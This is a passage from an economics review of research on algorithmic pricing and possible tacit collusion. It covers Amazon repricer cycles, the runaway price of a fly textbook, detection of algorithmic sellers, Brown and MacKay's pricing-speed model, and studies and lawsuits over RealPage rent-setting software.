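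The draft compared days with and without an executed reset across 831 products. On reset days, the seller's own price was about 7.7 percent higher, the average competitor's was 1.2 percent higher and the Buy Box price was 1.9 percent higher. This is the study's best evidence that resets cause rivals to raise their prices. It provides little evidence about the 11.4 percent figure, which reflects months of resetting rather than one day.

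A price that fell 9.67 percent and then rose 11.4 percent would end less than 1 percent above where it began. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of offers, but resetting may mostly have recovered what sellers had lost by undercutting each other. Buyers would still be worse off than if the lower prices had lasted, but the 11.4 percent rise taken alone would overstate the effect.

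### Why two simple rules can average the monopoly price

In Maskin and Tirole's 1988 theory of price cycles, sellers choose a new price at every turn. Prices fall to cost, and then each seller waits for the other to raise its price first, because whoever does so loses sales until the rival follows. This waiting requires random choices, which sellers cannot select from repricing menus. Musolff therefore modelled delegated strategies, in which each seller picks a rule and its settings, and the software then follows them mechanically.

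In a simple example, two sellers have no costs and the market buys 20 − p units at price p. A monopolist would charge 10, sell 10 units and earn 100 per period. One seller uses an undercutting rule and the other a resetting rule. They take turns to change price, in steps of 1. A computer search for settings that neither seller would want to change gives the resetter a ceiling of 16 and a floor of 4.

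The resetter makes no sales for one period at each reset, so it benefits from a longer cycle. But a longer cycle also takes the price further from 10, where there is the most profit to share. The market yields 64 per period at a price of either 16 or 4. If one end of the cycle were less profitable than the other, the resetter would do better to shorten that end and lengthen the other. The best cycle is therefore centred on 10, which makes the average price the monopoly price. The two are exactly equal only if the profit curve is symmetrical around the monopoly price, as it is here.

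The two sellers together earn 88 percent of the monopoly profit, compared with the about 50 percent they would earn in a Maskin and Tirole cycle. The undercutter has no reason to change its floor, because it gets a good share of the sales at high prices and never bears the loss from a reset. The arrangement holds because the undercutting rule always follows a price increase, without either seller threatening to punish the other.

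The result therefore depends on what the menu contains. A seller who stayed low when the rival reset would keep the Buy Box, and Bramante notes that sellers might choose a setting that does this. But high prices can also arise without a short menu. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) let two sellers choose any rule that sets their own price according to the competitor's, and revise it at random times. In every equilibrium of their model, both sellers earn more than they would under competition. In both models, sellers commit to a fast response for a while, which seems to be enough to weaken competition.

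### What happens if more sellers switch

In Musolff's model, prices are high only when one seller undercuts and the other resets. Two undercutters drive the price down to cost. So do two resetters, because each would rather settle just below the other's floor and take every sale. Sellers with fixed prices first find it profitable to switch to undercutting. As undercutters meet each other more often, some switch to resetting, and the market ends up with a mix of both.

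If a share γ of sellers undercuts and the rest reset, a random pair contains one of each with probability 2γ(1 − γ). Those pairs charge the monopoly price on average, and all other pairs charge cost. The average price is therefore at most halfway from cost to the monopoly price, when the two groups are equal in size. With the values in the draft's simulation, about 79 percent of sellers undercut, so the average price is a third of the way from cost to the monopoly price. The finding about monopoly prices applies to products whose prices cycle, and the model does not predict it for the marketplace as a whole.

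A third of the way up could still be a large increase if sellers had been charging close to cost. In the simulation, prices dip before they climb, so a fall in prices after adoption is consistent with the model and could come before a rise.

More sellers make cycles harder to sustain. If several of them undercut the lowest price, they keep undercutting each other and ignore the seller who resets. Musolff found that a cycle can survive with two resetters and one undercutter, but the median product had eight offers. Many of those were priced too high to compete, which helps explain why the clearest results come from markets with few serious competitors.

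### How common the cycles were

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* calls cycling "still relatively rare", even though every product in the sample had at least one merchant with a repricing tool. Both the paper and the abstract of an earlier version, for the University of Pennsylvania's *Theory Seminar*, warn that prices could rise significantly, but the earlier abstract doesn't say that cycling is relatively rare.

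Musolff's detection program found exactly one cycling offer on a product 1.49 percent of the time. When it found at least one, it found two in about 35 percent of cases. These figures imply that it detected some cycling a little over 2 percent of the time. A true cycle needs two sellers, so some of the single detections are probably noise, or else the program missed the other seller.

The program used a deliberately strict test, which required at least seven steps in each cycle, prices that fell continuously between peaks, and at least four cycles in a row. A delay in Amazon's notifications could make a real cycle fail the test. The true share is therefore likely to be higher, though the data contain no evidence that cycling was the market's normal state. Price histories for 10,000 best-selling products show that cycles became much more common after Amazon introduced its notifications in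 2013.

High prices are harder to detect when they don't cycle. Vendors also let sellers match a rival's price exactly, and Musolff points out that when two sellers both do this, prices may quickly settle at the monopoly level. Without reliable data on margins, these stable prices look just like ordinary competition. The rarity of cycling therefore doesn't show that matching rules rarely kept prices high.

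### Who did the coordinating?

The company's clients used rule-based repricers, so none of this required a program to learn. Somebody at a vendor had designed the resetting rule to push prices up. Repricing companies are open about this aim. The Sling, a competition policy site, quotes them advertising that their products "avoid price wars" and "look to raise prices 24/7" once a client has won the Buy Box.

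Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, tested how much such design choices matter. They paired 966 online participants, who wrote pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial repricers. Each pair's rules competed over 50 periods, and participants could revise them after each of five contests. A warning about price wars raised average prices, and prices rose most when the warning came with a button that set a starting price of 10, the maximum, and then matched the rival's price. A chatbot that gave only neutral advice had no significant effect. A vendor's suggestion was therefore enough to bring two strangers closer to the same high price. The participants were not professional sellers, but they faced much the same choices.

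Even so, this was not an agreement between sellers. The running-shoe cycle also shows that shared pricing software isn't necessary, since only one of the two sellers was a client of the company. A price cycle does not by itself establish collusion. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021) points out that economists now usually reserve "tacit collusion" for strategies built on monitoring and punishment, which are not prominent in these cycles. By that definition, Musolff's title is too strong, although the resetter was trying to raise a rival's price and often succeeded.

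Cycles are also weak evidence of how sophisticated the software is. In the experiment that Bramante describes, one account used a commercial repricer advertised as artificial intelligence, and the other used a plain undercutting rule. Prices cycled between 2.00 and 2.65, much as they do on Amazon, because the researchers had set the commercial program to return to the maximum whenever it reached the minimum. The commercial program lost to the simple rule, holding the featured position less than half the time. The test lasted only a day and a half, though, and the program might have improved with more time.

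Coordination on Amazon may, in one sense, have emerged without a plan. In the model, each seller considers only current profit, and the mixture of undercutters and resetters arises without anyone intending it. Vendors and sellers may have arrived at this mixture over years of abandoning rules that lost money. If so, the people choosing the software learned by trial and error, while the software itself kept applying fixed rules.

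## Marketplaces and online shops watched from outside

Few researchers see a repricing company's records. Most collect prices from public web pages and must infer from those prices alone which sellers use software and what rules it follows. Occasionally this is easy, as a biologist found in 2011 when his laboratory needed another copy of a textbook.

### The $23.7 million book

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how the prices of two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology, kept rising on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost more than a million dollars each. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

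Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) gives the exact starting prices as $1,730,045.91 for profnath and $2,198,177.95 for bordeebook. In the next round, profnath's price rose to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, or $2,194,441, and bordeebook's rose to 1.270589 times that, or $2,788,233. Another round took them to $2,783,493 and $3,536,675, the latter within a dollar of the price Eisen saw.

Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three rounds. Ten rounds from the starting prices lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Reaching that peak from a more ordinary price of $135 would take 51 rounds, or about seven weeks at one round a day, so probably nobody had looked at the listing for some time.

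On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price was back up to $237.19 four days later. No whole number of repricing rounds from either reset price gives that figure, so one of the sellers may have changed something.

Each rule makes some sense by itself. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the competition. He guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it needed a markup. The prices exploded only because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If bordeebook had used 1.001, both prices would have drifted down towards zero.

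The two programs interacted without coordinating. Neither rule took profit into account, and there was no profit to share at these prices. Neither seller was deterring the other from cutting its price, since bordeebook's rule followed profnath's price down as readily as up. The price was certainly supracompetitive, but there was no level at which either seller would have wanted to keep it.

### Recognising algorithmic sellers by correlation

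Most sellers' pricing rules are harder to infer. In two rounds of data collection in 2014 and 2015, Chen and colleagues recorded the offers for 1,641 best-selling products on Amazon every 25 minutes. They looked for sellers whose prices closely followed someone else's by comparing each seller's prices over time with the lowest price among the other sellers, the second-lowest price, and Amazon's own price.

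They counted a seller as algorithmic if its prices had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the targets, meaning that the two series mostly rose and fell together, and if it had changed its price at least 20 times. They set the second condition because a few matching changes could be a coincidence. This gave 543 sellers across 513 products, which was 2.4 percent of all sellers in the data but 38 percent of those with at least 20 price changes. Lowering the minimum to 10 changes raised the count to 918. Without a list of sellers that actually used pricing software, they could not check which count was more accurate.

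About 70 percent of the algorithmic sellers that followed the lowest price stayed within a dollar of it. Those that followed Amazon charged more, and some set prices 15 to 30 percent above Amazon's. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects Amazon's commission, about 15 percent in most categories, which Amazon does not pay on its own sales. One seller was willing to charge as little as $12 but mostly charged up to 40 percent more because its competitors did.

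Algorithmic sellers rarely had to be the cheapest to do well. They won the Buy Box more often than other sellers at almost every position in Amazon's ranking, probably because they had far more customer feedback. Buy Box prices also changed more on the products they sold. Of those products, 2 percent kept the same Buy Box price throughout, compared with 20 percent of the others.

None of this shows whether the software raised prices. The method would also miss coordination in which two programs settled on a high price and stayed there, because they would change prices too rarely to count as algorithmic. Most pairs of programs ended up this way in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues.

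### When coordination might lower prices

The most recent large study of prices on Amazon uses a looser version of the same test. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, searched Amazon for more than 2,000 product keywords every three hours and collected data on about 2 million products. They counted a seller as using an algorithm if the price of its product had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the average price in the same search results. By this measure, 31 percent of sellers in the average market used one.

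That is more than ten times the share in the earlier study, and the spread of software probably does not explain all of the difference. A correlation of 0.3 is weak, and holiday sales or a change in wholesale costs could produce it among sellers who never look at each other's prices. Zhao and Berman report that their results hold at other thresholds, but changing the threshold does not remove these common causes.

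They also compared changes in products' positions with changes in their sales to estimate how far down the results shoppers look. Having more algorithmic sellers was associated with higher prices in markets where shoppers looked at many products, and with lower prices in markets where they looked at few.

Zhao and Berman attribute the lower prices to coordination over advertising. Sellers on Amazon bid against each other for the sponsored positions at the top of the page, which are worth most when shoppers don't scroll far. Suppose two sellers each spend $3 on advertising per unit sold. If both bid almost nothing, they still share the top position and save most of the $3. Each unit then costs less to sell, which makes a lower price more profitable. In their simulations, Q-learning programs that controlled both prices and bids reached this outcome when searching took shoppers enough effort,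 and prices ended up below the competitive benchmark.

The Amazon data fit this account but are weak evidence for it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that prices fall where algorithms are common and shoppers consider few options. The main comparison is between different markets, which may differ in other ways, although the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for product category. The test for algorithms also cannot distinguish a program that learns to set prices and bids, which is the kind the theory describes, from one that matches a rival's price. If the researchers are right, studies that test only for high prices will miss some coordination, which may do buyers little harm.

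Amazon's own rules are another possible reason why prices move together. Amazon sometimes suppresses the Buy Box, so that a product page shows no default offer. Gleason, Zhang and Wilson (2026), in *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon*, found that such products immediately fell sharply in the search results, lost all their advertising placements within 12 hours and had sales ranks 12 percent worse after two days. A seller who expected this penalty for being cheaper on another site might raise the price there, which would look like coordination between the two shops. The researchers found no systematic short-run effect on other sites' prices, but they collected their data five years after Amazon had dropped its explicit price parity policy and six months after the US Federal Trade Commission had sued the company, so sellers could have adjusted their prices long before.

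### Two algorithms on one product page

*Algorithms in the Marketplace* (Wieting and Sapi, 2021) examines more directly what happens when pricing algorithms compete with each other. It uses more than two months of prices for around 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. Bol.com also has a Buy Box, and the effect of algorithmic sellers on the Buy Box price depended on how many sellers there were.

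Prices were particularly high when two algorithmic sellers competed on a product with a medium number of sellers in total. With enough competitors, algorithmic sellers competed especially hard and reduced the Buy Box price. They also reduced prices on products with only one seller. Wieting and Sapi's explanation is that a manager with a large catalogue cannot adjust every price by hand, so many prices stay above the level that would be best for the seller until software corrects them.

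The draft describes the high prices with two algorithms as consistent with collusion. The studies of German petrol stations and of resetting on Amazon also found the clearest price increases where there were few competitors. But sellers choose which products to price with software. If they prefer products with good margins and one strong rival, pairs of algorithms will appear where prices are already high.

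Wieting and Sapi also found several pricing patterns that economists often associate with collusion, but simple rules can generate such patterns too, as acknowledged in a 2024 version of the study. The Bol.com results are therefore better evidence that high prices can accompany the use of two algorithms than that either algorithm learned to collude. Hanspach, who had joined as a third author, lists the paper in an undated CV as "revise and resubmit" at a journal.

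### Five shops with different timetables

Software might also cause high prices without collusion. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) offer the main rival explanation, that some firms can change prices faster than others.

Brown and MacKay collected about 3.6 million hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. Allergy medicine makes it easy to compare retailers because a box of 70 Claritin tablets is the same wherever it is sold. They refer to the retailers only by letter, so it is not clear which is which. The figures below are from the October 2021 version of their paper.

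| Retailer | When its prices change | Products with a price change on an average day | Price of identical products compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any hour | 37% | – |
| B | any hour | 9% | +6.6% |
| C | daily, 3 to 6 am | 0.8% | +9.6% |
| D | weekly, early on Sunday | 2% | +28% |
| E | weekly, early on Sunday | 2% | +33% |

Retailers that could change their prices faster charged less. The gaps were wider among products that all five retailers sold, with retailers D and E charging 36 and 40 percent more than retailer A.

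The fast retailers also responded to the slow ones. When D changed a product's price on a Sunday, A made 0.8 more changes to its own price for that product over the next three days than in weeks when D left the price alone, and B made 0.3 more. Normally, A made 5.7 changes in that time and B made 0.9. The comparison ignores the direction of the changes, so it doesn't show whether A and B undercut D. The full reaction took two or three days, even though both retailers could change a price within the hour. Brown and MacKay suggest that collecting and processing rivals' prices may take time.

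Speed may not be the reason for the price gaps, since a retailer with cheaper delivery could charge less and also have better software. To test this, Brown and MacKay compared packs that differed only in the number of tablets, which let them separate the part of the price that rises with quantity from a fixed part that should reflect shipping and handling. Differences in the fixed part explained little of the gaps. They accept that the slower retailers' customers may be less sensitive to price, which would be hard to rule out with only five retailers.

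### How a fast rival can raise both prices

Brown and MacKay illustrate the mechanism with a two-firm example, whose numbers are scaled up here to resemble dollar prices. Two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing. Each sells 100 units a week if their prices are equal, and every dollar of price difference shifts 10 weekly sales from the more expensive shop to the cheaper one.

If both set their prices once a week at the same moment, both charge $10 and earn $1,000. This is the competitive benchmark.

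Now suppose that one shop gets software that can change its price at any time, while the other still sets its price on Sundays. Whatever the slow shop charges, the fast shop immediately chooses the price that earns it the most. In this example, that price is always halfway between $10 and the slow shop's price. The slow shop knows this, so it can work out the results of each price in advance:

| Slow shop's price | Fast shop's response | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
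|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $12 | $11.00 | $1,080 | $1,210 |
| $15 | $12.50 | $1,125 | $1,562.50 |
| $16 | $13.00 | $1,120 | $1,690 |

The slow shop makes the most profit by charging $15. It sells only 75 units because its rival is cheaper, but it earns more on each one. Both shops earn more than before, and buyers pay more at both.

If the slow shop cut its price from $15 to $11.25, its profit would fall to $1,055, because the fast shop would respond by cutting its own price from $12.50 to about $10.63. If the fast shop stayed at $12.50, the same cut would raise the slow shop's profit to about $1,266. An ordinary competitor could not be relied on to respond so quickly. The software makes the response certain, which is what Brown and MacKay mean by commitment.

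The slow shop keeps its price high because it expects a response to a cut, so the mechanism is closely related to tacit collusion. But in tacit collusion, both firms forgo a price cut that would raise profit today because they fear the later consequences. Here, the fast shop always undercuts its rival by whatever amount is most profitable, and never sacrifices profit to punish anyone.

The slow shop may not want to catch up either. If both shops could change prices at any moment and neither was tied to a rule, the price would return to $10 and the slow shop would lose $125 a week. This could help explain why large retailers still change prices only on Sundays, though old computer systems and the need to coordinate with physical stores are simpler explanations.

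The outcome changes again if both shops use fast software that follows a fixed rule until somebody rewrites it. If both rules are "charge $10 plus a third of the rival's price", they hold together only when both shops charge $15. Each shop then earns $1,500, the most they could earn by colluding. If one shop cuts its price to $14, the other's software lowers its price to $14.67 and the shop that cut earns $1,493, so neither has a reason to change.

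Brown and MacKay don't regard this as collusion because the rules don't depend on the past and contain no harsh punishment. That view is more debatable here than in the case of one fast shop. A shop facing a rival at $15 could earn $1,562.50 by charging $12.50, but its own rule prevents it from doing so. In their model, suitable rules can also sustain almost any other price. Brown and MacKay expect high prices partly because of a simulation in which firms tried out rules and kept those that raised profits.

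To estimate how much pricing speed matters in practice, Brown and MacKay fitted a model with all five retailers to the allergy data. It implies that average prices were 5 percent higher, and profits 10 percent higher, than if all the retailers had set prices simultaneously. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, because the data contain no period in which the retailers had equal speed.

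### Telling speed from collusion

The most useful evidence would come from markets with different combinations of fast and slow firms, because under the simplest version of Brown and MacKay's explanation, speed alone should raise prices even when only one firm has fast software. The German petrol study found no price rise in that case, and Brown and MacKay acknowledge that its results point to collusion or to fixed rules on both sides. This counts against the speed-only version of their explanation but not against the version based on fixed rules.

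Another test would be possible if a retailer changed how often it updates its prices. Suppose D moved from weekly to hourly pricing. If the difference in speed between D and A had been keeping prices up, the gap between their prices should shrink and both prices should fall. If prices rose instead, that would be more consistent with collusion, or with rules like the one that held both shops at $15.

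Knowing which firm raises prices first would also help. In the speed explanation, the slow firm chooses a high price and the fast firm settles below it. That explanation doesn't cover a fast firm that raises its price and waits for slower firms to follow, as the Federal Trade Commission alleges Amazon did with Project Nessie.

Retailers' responses to a brief price cut could be even more informative. Suppose a slow retailer lists a product too cheaply by mistake and corrects the price a week later. A fast retailer that is maximising only its current profit should lower its own price moderately and raise it again as soon as the mistake is corrected. If it were waging a price war to punish the rival, it would cut further than its current profit justifies, or keep its price low after the rival's had recovered.

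Public prices would show how long the response lasted, but not whether the cut was deeper than profitable, which depends on costs and sales.

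## Rental housing: testing whether shared software makes landlords act as one

A commercial database of US apartments records each building's rent and occupancy, so researchers can estimate demand instead of relying on prices alone. They also know which vendor's software many landlords used, so they can compare competitors that use the same program with competitors that use different ones. The German petrol study could not make this comparison.

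### How the software sets a rent

RealPage, a Texas company, estimates that it has at least 80 percent of the US market for software that recommends rents. In December 2017 it bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), and in 2020 it launched AI Revenue Management (AIRM) as the successor to its older product, YieldStar. Much of what is publicly known about these programs comes from the US Justice Department's complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint's claims are allegations, and RealPage settled without a court finding that it had broken the law.

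According to the complaint, YieldStar and AIRM produce a new recommendation every day for each floor plan in a building, such as its one-bedroom apartments:

1. The software selects similar buildings nearby and uses their signed leases to calculate a range of market rents. It never recommends a rent below the bottom of this range, but it can go above the top.
2. It compares the number of leases signed so far with a forecast. If the two differ, it recommends a change in rent. Even if leasing is on track, it recommends an increase when the range of competitors' rents has moved up.
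3. It decides on the size of the change by estimating how many leases the building would gain or lose at each rent. This estimate also draws on leases at other buildings.
4. The property manager accepts or overrides the result, and the software turns it into a rent for each apartment and length of lease. It charges more for leases that would end when many other apartments are due to become vacant.

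The data include renewals, applications, future vacancies and rents after discounts, most of which a landlord could not find on a competitor's website. RealPage collected such data on more than 16 million apartments, although only about 3 million were priced with YieldStar or AIRM. LRO users instead typed in competitors' rents themselves, after looking them up on public websites or asking the competitors.

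RealPage says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than competitors' rents. Managers can also reject the software's recommendations, though the complaint alleges that RealPage made this tedious by requiring a written business reason each time. Between 2017 and mid-2023, 40 to 50 percent of final rents were within 1 percent of the recommendation, and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent. The 5 percent range is wide, though. On a $1,500 rent it allows a difference of $75, which is more than any estimate below of what coordination adds.

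RealPage's products are shared pricing software, the second of the four routes described earlier, so competing landlords who use them do not rely on separate programs that learn each other's behaviour by trial and error. AIRM uses machine learning, but RealPage retrains its models on pooled data three or four times a year.

### Who used it, and how rents responded

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied annual rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They identified software users by hand from archived conference surveys, vendors' press releases and social media posts. Pricing software was in use at 25 percent of the buildings and for 34 percent of the apartments by 2019, and all 20 of the largest management companies used it.

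This is a more direct record of adoption than the price patterns used in the German study, and the total of 2.42 million apartments is close to the roughly 2.55 million that RealPage's own figures imply. But the database lists each building's manager only as of 2019. If a software user took over a building in 2015, the researchers may date the building's adoption to years before the takeover. They argue that this error would make a real effect look smaller.

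Landlords who used the software charged about 4 percent less than comparable buildings without it in 2009, during the recession, and about 3 percent more by 2015. Coordinating landlords would have no reason to undercut competitors in a recession, so the software evidently also helped them respond to changes in demand, which Calder-Wang and Kim call responsive pricing.

They also report that adopters filled more apartments during the recession, as one would expect from responsive pricing. The evidence for this is weaker, because only one of their three methods gives a statistically significant increase in occupancy for 2009, of about a quarter of a percentage point. The method that uses an instrument for adoption gives a small decrease in occupancy and a fall in rents of about 16 percent, four times as large as in the other two.

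Responsive pricing and coordination both predict higher rents in a recovery, so higher rents alone can't distinguish between them. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore looked at whether adopters behaved differently when more of their neighbours used the same software. As the software spreads, adopters' rents and occupancy should move in the same direction if it only helps landlords keep up with demand, but rents should rise and occupancy should fall if it coordinates them.

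The researchers found the second pattern by comparing census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people. Going from no YieldStar use in a tract to universal use was associated with rents about 4 percent higher and occupancy 4 percentage points lower at YieldStar buildings. For LRO, the figures were about 7 percent and 5.6 points. The YieldStar rent effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers used zip codes instead of tracts or allowed for separate trends in each submarket, a district within a metropolitan area. Rising costs in areas where the software was spreading could also produce the pattern, so they turned to a conduct test.

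### How the conduct test works

A landlord's markup is the rent minus the cost of letting one more apartment. Nobody outside the company knows that cost, but the two theories imply different values for it. The test compares the two sets of implied costs to see which looks more like real costs.

Calder-Wang and Kim first estimate demand, using data from ten cities, including Atlanta, Seattle and Los Angeles, for 2009 to 2019. In their model, each household chooses between apartments according to rent, number of bedrooms, age of the building and other features, and its preferences depend on income, age and family size. They estimate that a building that alone raises its rent by 1 percent loses about 3 percent of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data did so together, they would lose only about 1.3 percent.

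These estimates determine the most profitable markup under each theory. A landlord who maximises only its own profit counts the full rent from every tenant who leaves as lost. A landlord who maximises joint profit with other users of the same software counts a smaller loss, because some of those tenants will move to the other users' buildings. The joint-profit markup is therefore higher, especially where many similar buildings nearby use the same software.

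Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives the implied costs. Here is an invented example with two buildings that cost the same to run:

| | Building A: few neighbours use the same software | Building B: many neighbours use the same software |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rent | $1,410 | $1,500 |
| Markup if each landlord maximises its own profit | $500 | $500 |
| Implied cost | $910 | $1,000 |
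| Markup if users of the same software maximise joint profit | $510 | $600 |
| Implied cost | $900 | $900 |

Competition would explain the rents only if Building B cost $90 more to run, which would be odd if the buildings differ only in their neighbours' software. Joint profit maximisation explains both rents without a cost difference, so it fits better.

Buildings differ in cost, so the researchers allowed for fixed differences between buildings and for costs that rise as a building fills up. They then checked whether the remaining, unexplained cost was related to things that should affect only the markup. For example, a similar building opening nearby puts downward pressure on an existing building's rent but should not make the existing building more expensive to run.

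For each theory, they multiplied the unexplained cost by the difference in markups that these outside factors predict, averaged the result over all apartments and squared it. Call this Q. The correct theory should give a Q near zero. The test statistic is

T = (Q for own profit − Q for joint profit) / standard error of the difference.

A positive T favours joint profit maximisation, and a T above 1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The test only compares how well two theories fit, and both could be wrong. The result would also be misleading if costs actually rose where the markup was expected to rise, for instance because landlords facing new competition spent more on service.

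### Same software and different software

For the years before RealPage bought LRO, the test favours joint profit maximisation among users of each program. The results table gives a T of 2.82 for RealPage users and 2.21 for LRO users, while the text gives 2.93 and 2.67; all four are significant. The result also holds when buildings with the same management company are treated as having one owner.

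They then tested whether RealPage users and LRO users coordinated with each other. Here T was only 0.46 for full coordination, and it stayed below 1.96 for every weaker form. The data thus favour coordination among users of the same software, but not between users of different software. The comparison between RealPage and LRO matters most for unintended coordination, because that is where it should have appeared if two separately developed programs had learned to keep rents high together.

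An insignificant result doesn't establish that the two groups competed, though. For a very weak form of coordination between them, T was 1.92, just short of significance, and positive in every version of the test. The comparison of census tracts gives some additional support for competition between the groups. LRO buildings charged clearly more where other LRO users were common, while the effect of nearby YieldStar users was small and statistically insignificant. YieldStar buildings showed the same pattern, with a clear effect from other YieldStar users and a small, insignificant one from LRO users.

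In the test, users of both programs appear to have coordinated, and the rent effect across census tracts is larger for LRO. This is surprising because LRO relied mostly on competitors' rents that users entered themselves. If landlords coordinate by pooling private data, the effect should be much weaker for LRO. Either a shared pricing method is enough to coordinate landlords, or the result reflects something else that LRO users had in common.

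Contact between landlords is one possible explanation. The complaint describes landlords emailing each other about renewal increases and discussing strategy at RealPage's user meetings. Those meetings were separate for LRO and for the other two products, so users of the same software may also have talked to each other more. Data on rents and occupancy alone cannot separate the software's effect from that of the meetings.

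RealPage's purchase of LRO was a possible test of whether shared software makes landlords act as one, since it brought two groups of landlords under one vendor. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant change in rents or occupancy in the submarkets where the merger mattered most. But the two programs kept separate databases, and only two years of data after the purchase are available, so the finding is weak evidence of what a real merger of the systems would do.

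### Could the coordination have been unintended?

Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the programs and do not claim to know how coordination arose. One possibility they raise is that the software misjudges demand. A building that raises its rent alone loses about 3 percent of its tenants for each 1 percent increase, but far fewer if its competitors raise theirs at the same time. A program that learns from periods when similar buildings all raised rents together will underestimate how many tenants a building would lose by raising its rent alone, and will recommend high rents to every landlord. This could happen without anyone planning it and without the program learning a strategy of retaliation.

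A vendor could also coordinate rents deliberately. Harrington has argued that vendors should prefer to recommend competitive rents, since recommendations that are too high would put customers off. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordination becomes more profitable as more landlords join, which could help a vendor keep its customers. The complaint quotes a RealPage vice president who saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing with each other. This suggests that the company at least welcomed higher rents across the market, but it doesn't show how the company's program calculated them.

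Pooling information might raise rents without any coordination. If a landlord learns that nearby buildings are full, it can charge more without counting on its competitors to cooperate. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are trying to separate this information effect from collusion. They work out which costs could explain the observed rents if every landlord maximized its current profit using whatever information it had, so they don't need to know what the software told each one. If no plausible cost could explain the rents, there would have to be another explanation, such as landlords expecting to be punished for undercutting. The abstract of their preliminary draft gives no estimate of how much each effect contributes.

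### $25, $53 or $70 a month

The dollar estimates depend on which landlords are assumed to coordinate:

| Source | Extra rent per apartment a month | Share of rent | Year | Who is assumed to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, abstract | $25 | 1.4% | 2019 | YieldStar users and LRO users, as two separate groups |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, conference slides | $53 | 3.0% | 2019 | All of RealPage's customers, as one group |
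| White House Council of Economic Advisers | $70 | 4% | 2023 | YieldStar and AIRM users, and LRO users, as two separate groups |

The slides, from a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026, present $53 as the average effect, but in the paper that figure is a hypothetical for a fully merged RealPage. The $25 figure is better supported, because the two programs were still separate in 2019 and the test for full coordination among all RealPage customers was not statistically significant (T = 1.48).

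The $25 is an estimate from the model, not an observed rise in rent. It assumes that users of the same software care as much about each other's profits as about their own. In the test, much weaker forms of coordination also fit the data better than competition does, and they would add less to rents. But the figure leaves out any increases by competitors without the software. Calder-Wang and Kim multiply it by 4.2 million apartments to get $105 million a month. They give the annual total as $1.5 billion, but twelve months at $105 million is about $1.26 billion.

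Another estimate from the model raises doubts about its precision. It implies that from 2016 to 2019, landlords without the software charged only 71 percent of their most profitable markup. If that markup were $500 a month, they would have charged $145 less, almost six times the estimated effect of coordination. These landlords may have been slow to raise rents during the recovery, but four years is a long time for such a delay. The model may instead overstate how much a competing landlord can profitably charge.

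The White House estimate, published in December 2024, adds little evidence that landlords coordinated. The council assumed they did, citing the earlier work by Calder-Wang and Kim, and calculated the cost from rents and software use in each metropolitan area. Its estimate, which it describes as an approximation, is almost three times the $25. Both estimates treat the two groups of users separately, so the difference must come from the council's data and its rougher estimates of demand.

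### Are apartments too full for coordination to pay?

Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, accept an estimate of about 1.5 percent and attribute its small size to high occupancy, which was 94.3 percent across US apartments in February 2026. If one landlord raises its rent while nearby buildings are full, its tenants cannot move to them. Competition between the buildings is therefore already weak, and coordination adds little to rents. In the paper's simulations, the gap between coordinated and independent rents shrinks as occupancy rises. Froeb and his coauthor Tschantz have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

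This is a fair criticism of the demand model, which lets tenants move to a building whether or not it has a vacancy. But vacancies may not run out very often. The average building in Calder-Wang and Kim's data has 194 apartments, about 11 of which would be empty at that occupancy rate. They estimate that a building that raised its rent by $25 would lose about eight households, fewer than two of which would move to another building in the data. The other buildings would usually have room for them, even if some of the empty apartments were between tenants.

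In those same figures, about 79 percent of tenants who leave one of these buildings choose a rental outside the data, such as a house or a smaller block. A simpler explanation for the small effect may be that landlords who coordinate would still lose most of these tenants.

Doane and his co-authors also compare their 1.5 percent increase in rent with the 28 percent increase in margin that an early version of the German petrol study reported for pairs of stations. But at the average German margin, a 28 percent increase in margin raised the pump price by only about 1.7 percent, so the two effects are nearly the same as a share of what buyers pay.

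Occupancy was lower where more neighbours used the same software, which is hard to reconcile with two other possible effects of better information. Landlords who know which competitors are full can cut rents when those competitors have vacancies, which may lower average rents. Better forecasts may also make landlords less inclined to keep an apartment empty in case a better-paying tenant turns up.

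### The lawsuits and the Canadian inquiry

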